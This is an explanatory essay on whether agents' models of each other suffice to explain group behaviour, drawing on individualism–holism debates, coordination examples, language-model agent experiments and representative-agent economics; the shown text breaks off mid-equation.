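# Whether individual partner models suffice to explain the collective behaviour of agent groups

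## What is a partner model, and what would it take for partner models to explain a group?

A partner model is one agent's representation of what another agent believes, wants and is likely to do. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as a driver, a firm or a computer program. A belief is information, true or false, that an agent holds about the world and that can affect what the agent does. Using the word "belief" this way doesn't imply consciousness.

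Any group whose members interact contains many partner models. Suppose an observer could read all of them, one agent at a time. Whether the observer would then know what the group will do, and why, depends on what a partner model contains and what counts as knowing why.

### Models, beliefs about beliefs, and rules for acting

Computer scientists have built partner models into software for decades. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of that work, defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and predicts the agent's next action, its goal, or the class of behaviour it belongs to (such as "defensive" or "aggressive"). One of the oldest examples, from 1951, is fictitious play, in which each player counts how often the other has made each move and takes those frequencies as the other's strategy. Models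 can be much richer than this. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as promising a design in which an AI system keeps an explicit record of its hypotheses about the other party, separate from its own state, with the evidence and uncertainty behind each one.

Some beliefs in a partner model are about other beliefs. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives the standard case. Suppose you and I want to meet, don't mind where, and must each choose a place without hearing from the other. The best place for me is wherever you will go. My belief about where you will go is a first-order belief. But you are choosing by the same reasoning, so to work out where you will go, I need to know where you expect me to go. A belief about what another agent believes is a second-order belief. More generally, Lewis defines an expectation of order $n+1$ as an expectation about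 someone else's expectation of order $n$.

A second-order belief is correct when it matches what the other agent believes, even if the other agent is wrong. The difference shows up in measurements. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had language models negotiate in 160 pairs over five issues, with each side's priorities hidden from the other. Asked afterwards for the partner's top priority, the models named it correctly 51.2% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Asked what the partner took *their* top priority to be, they matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time. They were better at predicting a belief that was often false than at finding out the fact it was about, presumably because both sides had read the same conversation. (This is one kind of task and two families of models, so the figures themselves may not travel far.)

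To predict what an agent will do, an observer needs both its partner model and its response rule, which gives the probability of each action given what the agent sees and remembers. In another of Lewis's cases, campers looking for firewood want to go in different directions, since whoever arrives second finds nothing. Two people who each expect the other to go north will both go north if they want to meet but south if they want firewood, even though their partner models are the same in both cases.

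An experimenter can also measure a response rule without knowing whether a partner model produces it. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did so for language models placed in the role of social-media users. Their rule is a function $f(m,k)$, the probability that an agent shares a post when $m$ of the $k$ accounts it follows have shared it. When one of the three accounts an agent followed had shared a post asserting a universal right to own a gun, the agent shared it with probability $f(1,3) = 0.82$. An experimenter cannot infer from this probability what, if anything, the agent represented about those three accounts.

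The interaction structure is who observes or meets whom, in what order, and from what starting state. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, it includes who follows whom and which agents share the post at the start. A collective outcome is a property of the whole group, such as which of two conventions wins or what fraction of the agents have shared the post by the time it stops spreading.

### Why language-model agents make the question practical

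A language model is a program that takes a passage of text, the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. A language-model agent is a language model run repeatedly, with software that treats each reply as an action. Each prompt describes the agent's current situation, often with a memory of past rounds. To produce a reply, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect specific information in the activations, such as whether the partner wants the higher price.

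Social scientists can seldom measure directly how a person responds to those around them, except in small controlled experiments, and people may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it. Baumann and Starnini point out that language-model agents remove much of this difficulty, because a researcher can describe a situation in a prompt, query the model as often as needed, then change one detail and repeat. They ran 200 queries for every combination of post, $m$ and $k$, over 147 different values of $k$, for a total of more than two million queries per post. They also note that an agent given the same prompt behaves the same in a measurement as in a population. That is true, but the difficult part is giving the agent the same prompt in both. Their agents had no memory, whereas an agent that carries a record of fifty past rounds meets situations in a population that nobody thought to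 test.

Researchers can also study partner models by asking questions. Li and colleagues paused each negotiation and asked the models about it, changing one factor at a time. But a model's answers can differ from whatever produced its behaviour, which is why researchers also examine activations. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) to predict the joint output of two simple interacting automata. They then used a linear probe to recover, almost perfectly, a running estimate of each automaton's hidden state from the transformer's activations. The transformer only observed the interaction, so the result concerns what a network can represent about several agents at once. We would need separate evidence to show that an agent taking part in an interaction holds such a model of its partners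 and acts on it.

### Three senses of "suffice"

The claim that facts about individuals suffice for a group's behaviour may mean that those facts determine the behaviour, that they let an observer predict it, or that they explain it.

Individual facts fix an outcome if two groups alike in all those facts could not differ in the outcome. Most philosophers accept ontological individualism, the general claim that individual facts fix social facts. But Brian Epstein argues in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (2009) that it is false unless it is weakened until it amounts to physicalism, roughly the view that the physical facts fix everything. This dispute matters very little for collective outcomes like the reach of a post. The reach is a count of who shared the post, so a full list of what every agent did fixes it trivially. Partner models do not include what the agents did, so whether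 they fix the outcome is a real question.

To forecast what a group will do, an observer must be able to work out the outcome beforehand with the data and computing power at hand. Knowing the facts that determine the outcome may not be enough. The code and inputs of a thousand deterministic programs determine what they will jointly do, but there may be no way to find out except to run them. An observer can also forecast an outcome without knowing any of the facts that determine it. Somebody who has watched a thousand pairs of visitors look for each other in the same town may safely predict that the next pair will meet at the station, with no idea what either of them believes.

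An explanation has to pick out what made the difference. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, hold that political phenomena result from the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, and that descriptions at the level of individuals nevertheless sometimes miss the properties that matter for explaining them. On that view fixing is cheap and explaining is not. (The quarrel over explanation is one of several between individualists and holists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* notes.)

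### Four kinds of information

An observer who wants to forecast or explain a collective outcome may hold any of the following:

1. partner models: what each agent represents about the others;
2. response rules: how each agent acts, given what it sees and remembers;
3. interaction structure: who observes or meets whom, in what order, from what starting state;
4. dependence between agents: any link between their states or actions that no description of a single agent records.

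Dependence is the least familiar of these, but a coin toss can illustrate it. Two friends choose between two restaurants, and each goes to the first on heads and the second on tails. They meet half the time if they toss separate coins, and every time if they both act on the same toss. Either way, each friend goes to each restaurant half the time, so an observer who watched only one of them could not tell whether they shared a toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) works out a variant in which each friend prefers a different restaurant, with a payoff of 2 for meeting at one's favourite, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for not meeting. Each friend can expect 2/3 if they randomise separately, each using the best odds given the other's, and 3/2 if they share a single toss.

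Albrecht and Stone put the condition in symbols. Write $H$ for the observed history and $a_j$ for the action of agent $j$. Two agents choose independently if

$$P(a_j, a_{j'} \mid H) = P(a_j \mid H)\,P(a_{j'} \mid H).$$

With separate coins, the chance that both friends go to the first restaurant is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, as the formula requires, but with one shared coin it is $\tfrac12$ and the formula fails. Agents that are independent in this sense can still react to each other's earlier actions, because those actions are part of $H$. Many modelling methods assume independence because it allows a separate model for each agent. The assumption does not hold when agents follow joint plans, and researchers on robot soccer have built models of entire teams instead.

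The amount of dependence between the friends' choices varies with what the observer has recorded. If $H$ also includes the result of the shared toss, each friend's choice becomes certain and the formula holds again. A fuller record can therefore show that seemingly unexplained dependence comes from the structure of the interaction, in this case that both friends see the same coin.

### Two agents and two places

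In Lewis's meeting problem, agents 1 and 2 can each go to place A or place B. They want to meet and do not care where. Each goes where it expects the other to go. This rule is sensible because the two places are equally good, so an agent has reason enough to choose A whenever it is more than 50% confident that the other will choose A.

If both expect A, both go to A and meet. If agent 1 expects A and agent 2 expects B, agent 1 goes to A, agent 2 goes to B, and they miss each other. Both partner models are wrong in the second case, and each alone predicts a meeting. An observer who knows both models can still predict the miss. Although the agents would like their models to be accurate, the observer only needs to know what the models contain. Given the rule, the partner models are therefore enough to predict the outcome of a single round.

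After the miss, the two agents try again, each copying the other's last choice. In terms of partner models, each expects the other to stay where it was. The result depends on when they move. In the table, the first letter is agent 1's place and the second is agent 2's.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | A, B | B, A | A, B | B, A |
| In turn, agent 1 first | A, B | B, B | B, B | B, B |
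| In turn, agent 2 first | A, B | A, A | A, A | A, A |

If the agents move at the same time, they swap places forever. If they move in turn, they meet at the first step and stay together, at B if agent 1 moves first and at A if agent 2 does. The starting beliefs and the rule are the same in all three rows, so an observer who knew both perfectly could not tell whether or where the agents will meet. Ehrlich and colleagues find the same gap in a more abstract setting, where two automata that take each other's outputs as inputs do not produce a definite sequence of events until the theorist decides which goes first.

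The outcome depends on the actual order of moves, which is a fact about the pair, even if the partner models also represent that order. Agent 1 might believe that it moves first, and an observer reading agent 1 would find that belief. But the belief might be mistaken, and a copier goes where its partner last went whatever it believes about the order.

The order of moves also matters for agents who, unlike the copiers, look ahead. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) studies two strategic players with identical interests who move alternately. If the players are patient enough, only one equilibrium payoff is possible, and it is the best one for both. When such players move simultaneously, they can stay at the worse meeting place forever, because as long as each expects the other there, neither gains by leaving alone. However, *On Asynchronicity of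 Moves and Coordination* (2015) treats a wider class of two-player games and shows that patient players who move asynchronously are sure to end up at the better equilibrium only if it is also the safer one, roughly the one to choose when the other player is equally likely to go either way. The effect of the order therefore depends on the payoffs too, which can't be seen in the copying example because A and B are equally good there.

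The same two copiers can illustrate dependence. They again start from A and B, but in every round each either copies the other's last choice or keeps its own, with probability ½ each. They agree as soon as exactly one of them copies. If each tosses its own coin, this happens with probability ½ per round, so they agree after two rounds on average. If they share one coin, so that both copy on heads and neither copies on tails, they never agree. If one coin picks which of them copies, they agree in the first round. In all three cases, an experimenter who watched either agent alone, for any length of time, would record a copier that copies at random in half of the rounds.

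## What do individualists and holists disagree about?

An observer who knows what both copiers believe and how they act still cannot say whether they will meet, because that depends on who moves when. The order of moves could be called a fact about the two individuals or a fact about the pair. Philosophers of social science have argued over this kind of question for more than a century. Methodological individualists hold that social scientists should explain social phenomena by the actions and attitudes of individuals. Methodological holists reply that some good explanations have to mention social phenomena, such as institutions or unemployment rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the vast majority of holists today want both kinds of explanation, so the argument is mostly about whether explanations in terms of individuals are enough.

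### From Weber to Watkins

The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the term "methodological individualism" in 1908. Hodgson, in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism* (2007), points out that Schumpeter used it only to mark off one branch of economics. In this branch, "pure theory", economists take for granted that people want certain goods and leave it to other sciences to find out why. Schumpeter used a different term, "sociological individualism", for the view that all social phenomena can be reduced to individual decisions that need no further social analysis, and he thought that view untenable.

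The sociologist Max Weber supplied the main argument for the method in *Economy and Society* (1922). He accepted that people often talk as if states had plans and companies suffered losses, but he wanted sociologists to treat such bodies as the product of what particular people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, his reason was that we can understand actions in a way we can't understand anything else in social life. Coughing is mere behaviour, for example, but apologising for the cough is an action with a motive that an onlooker can grasp. Only individuals have such motives, so an explanation that makes a social event intelligible has to refer to individuals and their motives.

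Friedrich Hayek, an economist of the Austrian school, applied this to prices. Suppose the price of wheat moves with the date of the first frost. A trader could forecast prices from the correlation alone, but Hayek thought we don't understand the correlation until we see that an early frost cuts the harvest, so sellers compete less on price and buyers compete more.

Hayek also came close to putting partner models at the centre of social science. Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, quotes him as saying that we can understand social phenomena only through "individual actions directed toward other people and guided by their expected behaviour". Yet one of Hayek's own examples shows that an explanation can be thoroughly individualist without containing partner models. Somebody walks through a wood by the easiest route and tramples the undergrowth a little. This makes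 the route slightly easier for the next walker, who is then more likely to take it, and after enough walkers there is a path that nobody planned. The explanation requires only the walkers' rule and the fact that they cross the same ground one after another. No walker has to believe anything about any other walker.

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had drawn the opposite conclusion in the 1890s. He held that the cause of a social fact (a suicide rate, say, or a custom) lies in earlier social facts, not in individual minds. He even claimed that any direct psychological explanation of a social phenomenon is sure to be false. Few would defend that claim now, but a weaker one survives. People learn their language, and with it much of what they expect of each other, from a society that existed before they did. Their beliefs therefore have social causes, and an explanation that starts from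 the beliefs leaves those causes out.

In the 1950s John Watkins, a student of the philosopher Karl Popper, made the individualist method a general standard. If we explain inflation by full employment, he said, we have a "half-way" explanation. We reach a "rock-bottom" explanation only when we deduce the large-scale event from statements about the "dispositions, beliefs, resources and inter-relations of individuals". The theorist can leave these individuals anonymous and give them typical dispositions. Some economists went further and used one imagined agent to represent everybody, which raises other difficulties. Watkins was mainly arguing against the idea that superhuman forces are at work in history.

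The problem with this standard is that a half-way explanation can be true and useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the fall in violent crime in the United States during the 1990s. New York and San Francisco used very different policing but saw similar falls, which is evidence against explanations based on policing. If researchers established that crime fell because there were fewer young men, that would be a discovery even if nobody learned what any offender was thinking.

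It is also unclear why explanations should stop at individuals, since their beliefs have causes too, such as their upbringing and their brains. One answer is that rational action needs no further explanation because we already understand it from the inside. Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, rejects both this answer and the worry behind it, because an explanation needs true premises, and asking what explains those premises is asking a new question.

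### Lukes's dilemma

Lukes raised the more basic question of what counts as a fact about an individual. He arranged the things we can say about a person from the least to the most social, starting with genes and brain states, then aggression and gratification, then power and co-operation, and finally voting and cashing cheques. A person can cash a cheque only if there are banks.

1. The individualist accepts an explanation of a social phenomenon as final only if it refers to nothing but facts about individuals.
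2. Some facts about individuals presuppose particular institutions, as cashing a cheque presupposes banks. Others do not.
3. If the individualist allows only facts that presuppose no institution, the rule throws out most of the explanations that people and sociologists accept, and nobody has shown how to replace them.
4. If the individualist also allows facts that presuppose institutions, the institutions remain in the explanation under another description.
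5. So the rule is either implausible or pointless.

For step 3, Lukes borrows an example from the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum. A visitor from Mars sees one man mark a piece of paper that another has passed him through iron bars. The Martian understands what happened once someone explains that a bank teller is certifying a withdrawal slip. An account that leaves out the bank can describe only the marks and the bars. On step 4, Lukes objects that the social phenomena have "merely been swept under the carpet", since a description of the teller already includes the bank.

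Hodgson frames the dilemma in terms of relations instead of institutions, which brings it closer to the case of the two copiers. In his version, individualism means explaining social phenomena either by individuals alone or by individuals plus the relations between them. He claims that nobody has ever done it with individuals alone. He offers no formal proof and says a single counterexample would refute him, but game theory makes the claim credible. A game has rules that determine what each player can do and what results. A theorist may explain those rules as the outcome of an earlier game, but that game has rules too.

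Watkins avoids this failure because his list of permitted facts includes "inter-relations". Hodgson objects to calling this individualism. A social structure is usually defined as a set of relations between individuals, so Watkins is explaining social phenomena by both individuals and social structures, and one could just as well call his approach "methodological structuralism".

The individualist's best reply is that individualism still has content once it admits relations, because it rules out laws of history that operate whatever people do and purposes that belong to nobody in particular. The philosopher Jon Elster found a good example in Marxist economics, where writers claimed that capitalists keep a "reserve army of the unemployed" to hold wages down. To do so, each firm would have to stop hiring while another worker would still bring in more than he cost. The firm would lose the profit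 from hiring him, while the lower wages would mostly benefit its rivals. So each firm has reason to go on hiring, whatever would suit capitalists as a class. We can see the error only by asking what each firm would gain.

So the rule still constrains explanations, even with relations included. Ylikoski distinguishes three versions of it. On the strongest, social properties explain nothing. On the intermediate version, they are placeholders for individual explanations still to come. On the weakest, they explain perfectly well, provided that somebody can show how individuals and their relations give rise to them. Most critics could accept the weakest version, and Ylikoski thinks it fits what individualists do in practice. Game theorists, for instance, mostly change the rules of a game and see how the outcome changes, so the interaction structure is one of their main explanatory variables.

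This reply keeps individualism from being trivial, but it requires accepting that facts about individuals taken one at a time are not enough. It can then be hard to find what individualists and holists still disagree about. *The Social and the Individual* (Baumann 2024) defends an "analytical individualism" that includes holism about explanation, and both Hodgson and Ylikoski suggest that the term "methodological individualism" may no longer be useful.

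### Composition, explanation and prediction

Part of the confusion comes from treating three claims about a group as one: that it is made up of individuals, that facts about those individuals explain what it does, and that an observer could predict what it does from those facts.

Lukes calls the composition thesis a truism, at least in the form "groups consist of people". Philosophers usually mean the stronger thesis of ontological individualism, and they call the relation it describes supervenience. For example, a football club cannot turn into a golf club while all its members keep the same beliefs and the same relations to each other. The relevant individual facts must cover everyone involved. *Supervenience and the social* (2015) quotes the philosopher Gregory Currie's remark that his being Prime Minister would depend on what others think and do as well as on his own thoughts and actions.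 Someone who studied only the Prime Minister, however thoroughly, could not tell that he held the office.

Hodgson notes that Watkins moved within a single passage from claiming that individuals make up social reality to claiming that they explain it. The second claim does not follow from the first. *Rescuing ontological individualism* describes this as the received view among philosophers of social science, who hold that individuals can make up social reality without explaining it. Hayek's wheat trader shows that prediction is different from both composition and explanation.

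### One pattern, many configurations

List and Spiekermann accept that groups are composed of individuals and ask when explanations in terms of individuals fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say social scientists need a holist explanation when three conditions hold. The system must have both lower-level and higher-level descriptions, such as individual properties and aggregates. Many different lower-level configurations must be able to produce the same higher-level property. That property must also have the same effects whichever configuration produces it. One example they give is the hypothesis that democracies do not go to war with one another. If true, it holds for democracies with very different citizens and leaders, so an account of what particular people thought in one of them would miss the pattern.

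A bank run is an example. A hundred depositors have one coin each in a bank that keeps thirty coins in its vault. If thirty-one or more depositors ask for their money on the same day, the bank cannot pay them all. There are about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ groups of exactly thirty-one depositors, and any one of them would break the bank. A complete and accurate history of the day would list the thirty-one who came and their reasons. But a reader might conclude from it that the bank failed because of those particular people, when it would also have failed if thirty-one others had come.

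Now suppose that one depositor owns forty of the hundred coins. She can break the bank by herself, so it matters whether she is in the queue. The number of people withdrawing then fails the third condition, and an explanation has to include who they were. So we have to find out case by case whether a group needs a group-level explanation. In a population of computer agents, an experimenter could test this directly by swapping which agents hold which beliefs while keeping the totals fixed. If the outcome doesn't change, it depends on the totals rather than on which agents hold which beliefs.

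An individualist can object that "thirty-one people withdrew their money" is already a statement about individuals. Watkins would surely have agreed, since he allowed his individuals to remain anonymous. Ylikoski objects more generally that arguments of this kind presuppose an agreed line between individual and social properties, when there isn't one. Zahle (2019), in *Limits to levels in the methodological individualism–holism debate*, also questions the picture of levels, because what people usually call individualist explanations span several levels at once. These objections count against the label "holist", but they don't affect the practical point that a complete list of individual states can hide which features of the list made a difference.

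### Program explanation

An older puzzle is how a group-level property could explain anything. If individuals' actions cause everything that happens in a bank run, there seems to be nothing left for the panic to cause. Around 1990, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed an answer they called program explanation.

Their standard illustration is a sealed glass flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. The molecules that struck a particular spot in the glass broke it directly. But at that temperature it was practically certain that *some* molecules would hit the glass hard enough, so it is informative to say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature "programs for" the crack, just as a computer program ensures a result that the circuits then bring about.

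An account of the molecules explains how the crack came about, while an account of the temperature shows that a crack would have come about even if those molecules had missed. Each account gives information that the other lacks, so Jackson and Pettit see no need to choose between them. Similarly, a panic among depositors makes it very likely that at least thirty-one of them will turn up, without determining which ones. Someone trying to prevent the next run needs to know about the panic, while explaining why a particular customer lost her savings may require knowing her place in the queue.

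Jackson and Pettit concede that the group-level property does not itself cause anything. List and Spiekermann make the stronger claim that robust group-level relations are themselves causal. The difference matters to metaphysicians, but under both accounts an observer would look for what would have stayed the same if the individuals had been different.

### Weak emergence

An observer who has every relevant detail and wants only to predict still faces a problem, which the philosopher Mark Bedau described in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the parts, the rules they follow and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step and seeing what happens.

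A favourite example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These two rules fully determine how the grid changes. People learned by running the game that the R-pentomino, a starting pattern of only five live cells, changes irregularly for 1,103 steps before it settles into still or regularly repeating parts.

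By contrast, the behaviour of the two copiers who swap places forever is not weakly emergent, because we can say where they will be after a million steps without working through the steps.

Bedau intended the definition to describe the system, not the limits of human calculation, so even an unlimited calculator would have to go through the steps. This makes weak emergence hard to establish, since failing to find a shortcut doesn't show that there is none. Weak emergence isn't mysterious, because the parts determine the whole, and anyone with the rules and a computer can check this. Someone who has run thousands of starting patterns may still be able to forecast the next one from experience.

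### An observer who knows every belief

In the earlier example of a hundred depositors with one coin each, an observer might know what every depositor expects all the others to do. If each depositor withdraws when he expects the bank to run out of coins, and they all have to decide at the same moment, by sealed letter, the observer can count those who expect a failure and say whether the bank will survive. Weber and Hayek would accept this as an explanation too, because it gives the depositors' reasons.

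If the depositors instead come to the bank one by one and look at the queue, their expectations change during the day, so the observer can no longer predict the outcome from the count of morning beliefs alone. The observer also needs to know who arrives when and who can see the queue. An individualist explanation that excludes relations leaves this information out. Watkins's version includes it as "inter-relations", but the observer still has to collect it separately, because none of the hundred partner models contains it.

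Durkheim would make a different objection, that an observer who starts from the depositors' beliefs might correctly predict today's run and still not know why runs happen in this town and not the next. The depositors may be nervous because another bank in the town failed last year.

List and Spiekermann, and Jackson and Pettit, would say that a correct forecast from all hundred depositors' beliefs does not fully explain the outcome. The observer would also have to vary the beliefs and see which changes save the bank. If only the number of frightened depositors mattered, most of what the observer knew would be irrelevant to the explanation.

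On Bedau's account, the observer could know the depositors' beliefs, the rule, the order of arrival and what each depositor sees of the queue, and still not know the answer. If there is no shortcut, the observer would have to work through the day one depositor at a time, and repeat this many times if any depositors act at random.

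## Can an average member stand for the group?

An observer trying to predict a bank run may have to work through a hundred depositors one at a time. It would be much quicker to imagine one typical depositor and ask what she would do. Economists take this shortcut when they use a representative agent, an imagined individual whose choices they treat as the choices of the whole group. In many models of a national economy, a single consumer represents every household.

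### Why economists wanted a single consumer

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, traces the use of a representative individual to a demand for "microfoundations". Economists wanted to derive the behaviour of the whole economy from the decisions of individuals, and most of them accepted a model in which a person chooses the best bundle of goods he can afford. They also wanted the economy to have exactly one equilibrium, meaning one set of relative prices at which supply equals demand for every good. With several equilibria, they may not be able to use the model to predict the effect of a new tax. They also wanted prices to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. A model with one consumer meets all these requirements.

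The Lucas critique made microfoundations seem much more urgent. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data can break down when a government tries to exploit it, because people adjust to the new policy. Suppose unemployment has usually been low in years of high inflation. One possible reason is that firms are surprised by higher prices, mistake them for a sign that customers want more of their own product, and hire. If the government creates inflation every year, firms come to expect it and stop hiring in response. So to predict a policy's effects, an economist should start from things the policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what they can produce, and work out from these how people will respond.

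This argument doesn't require there to be only one person. If anything, it is a reason for economists to pay attention to what different people expect. But one person was by far the easiest case to solve, and Jackson and Yariv (2018) report in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that representative agents became standard practice after Lucas's paper.

### When a group buys like one person

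In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when a single consumer can stand in for many. Write $D_i(p, y_i)$ for what person $i$ buys at prices $p$ with income $y_i$. A representative consumer with demand $D$ must satisfy

$$D\Big(p, \sum_i y_i\Big) = \sum_i D_i(p, y_i)$$

for every way of dividing the total income. Moving money from one person to another must therefore leave total purchases unchanged, and this happens only if everybody spends an extra pound in the same way. Suppose Anna spends 80p of each extra pound on food and Ben spends 50p. Taking £10 from Anna and giving it to Ben cuts their joint spending on food by £3. Their joint income is the same as before, so no formula that contains only joint income can be right both before and after.

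An Engel curve plots a person's purchases against income at fixed prices. Gorman's condition is that everyone's Engel curves are straight lines with the same slope. Gorman later showed that this leaves essentially two possibilities. Either all consumers have the same homothetic preferences, so a person with twice the income buys twice as much of everything, or they spend all of any extra income on one particular good. Kirman also mentions the case where people have different homothetic preferences but each person's share of total income never changes. He thinks few economists would find such assumptions plausible.

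Most modern models do not start from Gorman's demand functions. The theorist usually picks a type of preference, such as constant relative risk aversion, and gives the representative one value of it. (Relative risk aversion measures how reluctant people are to gamble a given fraction of what they have.) Jackson and Yariv ask whether a mixed population can have a representative of the same type as its members. Consider two people who share a reward $x$ and count equally, one with a coefficient of 0.2 and the other with a more cautious 0.8. By their formula, the pair's coefficient is

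$$\frac{0.2\,x^{-0.2} + 0.8\,x^{-0.8}}{x^{-0.2} + x^{-0.8}},$$

which comes to 0.76 when the reward is 0.01, 0.50 when it is 1 and 0.24 when it is 100. Both people have constant risk aversion, but the pair does not. With small rewards it behaves more like its cautious member and with large ones more like its bold member.

The requirement is stricter when each person has a separate reward. Jackson and Yariv prove that a representative of the members' own type then exists only if utility is linear in consumption, which means that nobody is risk-averse. In the shared case, a theorist could avoid the problem by giving the representative a different type of preference, but the representative would then no longer be a typical member of the group.

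### What survives adding up

Gorman asked when a group behaves like one person. Two decades later, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that one can say very little about a group's demand if one knows only that every member is a textbook consumer.

They considered an exchange economy, in which people bring goods to a market and trade them, and nobody produces anything. A person's excess demand at given prices is what he wants to have minus what he brought. Adding this up over everyone gives the aggregate excess demand $Z(p)$, and the economy is in equilibrium when $Z(p) = 0$ for every good. Aggregate excess demand inherits three properties from the individuals:

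- **Continuity.** A very small change in prices leads to a very small change in $Z$.
- **Walras' law**, $p \cdot Z(p) = 0$. At any prices, the goods people want to acquire are worth exactly as much as the goods they want to give up, because nobody can spend more than he has and nobody wants to spend less.
- **Homogeneity of degree zero**, $Z(\lambda p) = Z(p)$ for any positive $\lambda$. If every price doubles, people can afford exactly what they could before, so only relative prices matter.

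The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu result is that aggregate excess demand inherits nothing else from individual demand. In Debreu's version, for any function with these three properties, there is a group of textbook consumers whose aggregate excess demand equals that function at all prices above a minimum that can be set arbitrarily close to zero.

One of the properties lost in aggregation is the weak axiom of revealed preference. A textbook consumer who takes $x$ when he could have had $y$ will never take $y$ when he could have had $x$, but a group of such consumers may do both. Without some restriction of this kind, an equilibrium is not guaranteed to be unique or stable.

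For example, suppose people trade apples for pears, and let $p$ be the price of an apple in pears. By Walras' law the pear market clears whenever the apple market does, so we can ignore the pears. Let the excess demand for apples be

$$z(p) = -(p-1)(p-2)(p-3).$$

The theorem guarantees that some group of textbook consumers has this demand, at least away from a price of zero. This demand gives equilibria at prices 1, 2 and 3. Suppose, as economists usually do, that the price rises when people want more apples than there are and falls when they want fewer. At a price of 1.9, excess demand is about −0.1, so the price falls until it reaches 1. At 2.1, it is about +0.1, so the price rises until it reaches 3. The equilibrium at 2 is unstable, because after any small change the price keeps moving away from it. The other two are stable, and the starting price determines which one the market reaches.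 A single textbook consumer would have only one equilibrium, and it would be stable.

Having several equilibria can matter even when a change is small, because the market may not settle near its old price. Kirman describes the assumption that it will settle at the nearest equilibrium as full of pitfalls, and the apple market has one of them. Suppose the price starts at 3 and the demand for apples falls by the same amount at every price. If demand falls by 0.38, the price slides to about 2.63. If it falls by 0.40, there is no equilibrium near the old one, and the price drops to about 0.84.

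The theorem shows only what is possible, so it gives no reason to think that real markets have many equilibria. Debreu's proof also uses rather odd consumers, each of whom wants more of one favourite good whatever the prices are. One might reasonably suspect that strange aggregate behaviour comes only from groups whose members differ wildly from each other.

### The same tastes and different incomes

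This suspicion is wrong. In *Market Excess Demand in Exchange Economies with Identical Preferences and Collinear Endowments*, Kirman and Koch (1986) gave all consumers the same preferences and the same mixture of goods to start with, so that they differed only in how much of the mixture they had. Even then, any function with the three properties can be the group's excess demand. The theorist can also choose the distribution of wealth in advance, as close to equal as he likes, provided that it is not exactly equal.

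People with the same tastes buy different things when their incomes differ. A poor man may live on bread and a rich man with the same tastes on meat, so they react differently when the price of bread goes up. We can multiply one person's purchases by a hundred to get the purchases of a hundred people without error only if they all have exactly the same income as well as the same tastes.

Identical preferences alone do not guarantee a representative agent, and Mantel showed in 1976 that homothetic preferences alone do not either. If everyone has the *same* homothetic preferences, there is a representative agent who owns everything the individuals own, and the economy has a single equilibrium. But Gjerstad (1996), in *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences*, found several equilibria when the preferences were only nearly the same.

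A group of identical agents in different circumstances does not necessarily behave like one large copy of that agent. This applies to computer agents that all run the same program, and experiments are needed to find out whether the responses of language-model agents on a network can safely be averaged.

### Kirman's objections

Kirman concluded that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial", and he had four objections to it. One is that nothing justifies assuming that a group of maximising individuals acts like a maximising individual, which is what the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu result shows. (He goes further and says that there is "simply no direct relation" between individual and collective behaviour. This is too strong. The group's demand is the sum of the individual demands, and a sum is a perfectly direct relation. What is missing is any resemblance.)

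A representative who fits the group today may not fit it after a change of policy. Kirman's example is a margin requirement, which limits how much investors may borrow to buy shares. The rule affects only the investors who wanted to borrow more than it allows. One can still construct a representative for the whole market after the rule comes in, but it will differ from the old one, so an economist who used the old representative to predict the market's response would have been wrong. This looks very much like the Lucas critique applied to representative-agent models, which the critique itself helped to spread. The representative's preferences summarise how a particular group behaved under the old policy, so a new policy can change them just as it can change any other pattern in the data.

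Kirman also objects to using the representative's preferences to judge whether a change is good for people. Even if the representative's choices always match the group's, it may prefer the first of two situations when every member prefers the second. Kirman credits the first numerical example to Michael Jerison, whose 1984 example has two people with fixed shares of total income.

It is easy to build a case of this kind with Anna and Ben. Anna has a cold house and needs 30 units of fuel before anything else. She spends 80% of whatever is left on food and the rest on more fuel. Ben spends half his income on food and half on fuel. Gorman's condition fails for them, but suppose that each always has exactly half of their joint income $M$. If a unit of fuel costs $q$, their joint spending on food is

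$$0.8\left(\tfrac{M}{2} - 30q\right) + 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{M}{2} = 0.65M - 24q \approx 0.65\,(M - 36.9q).$$

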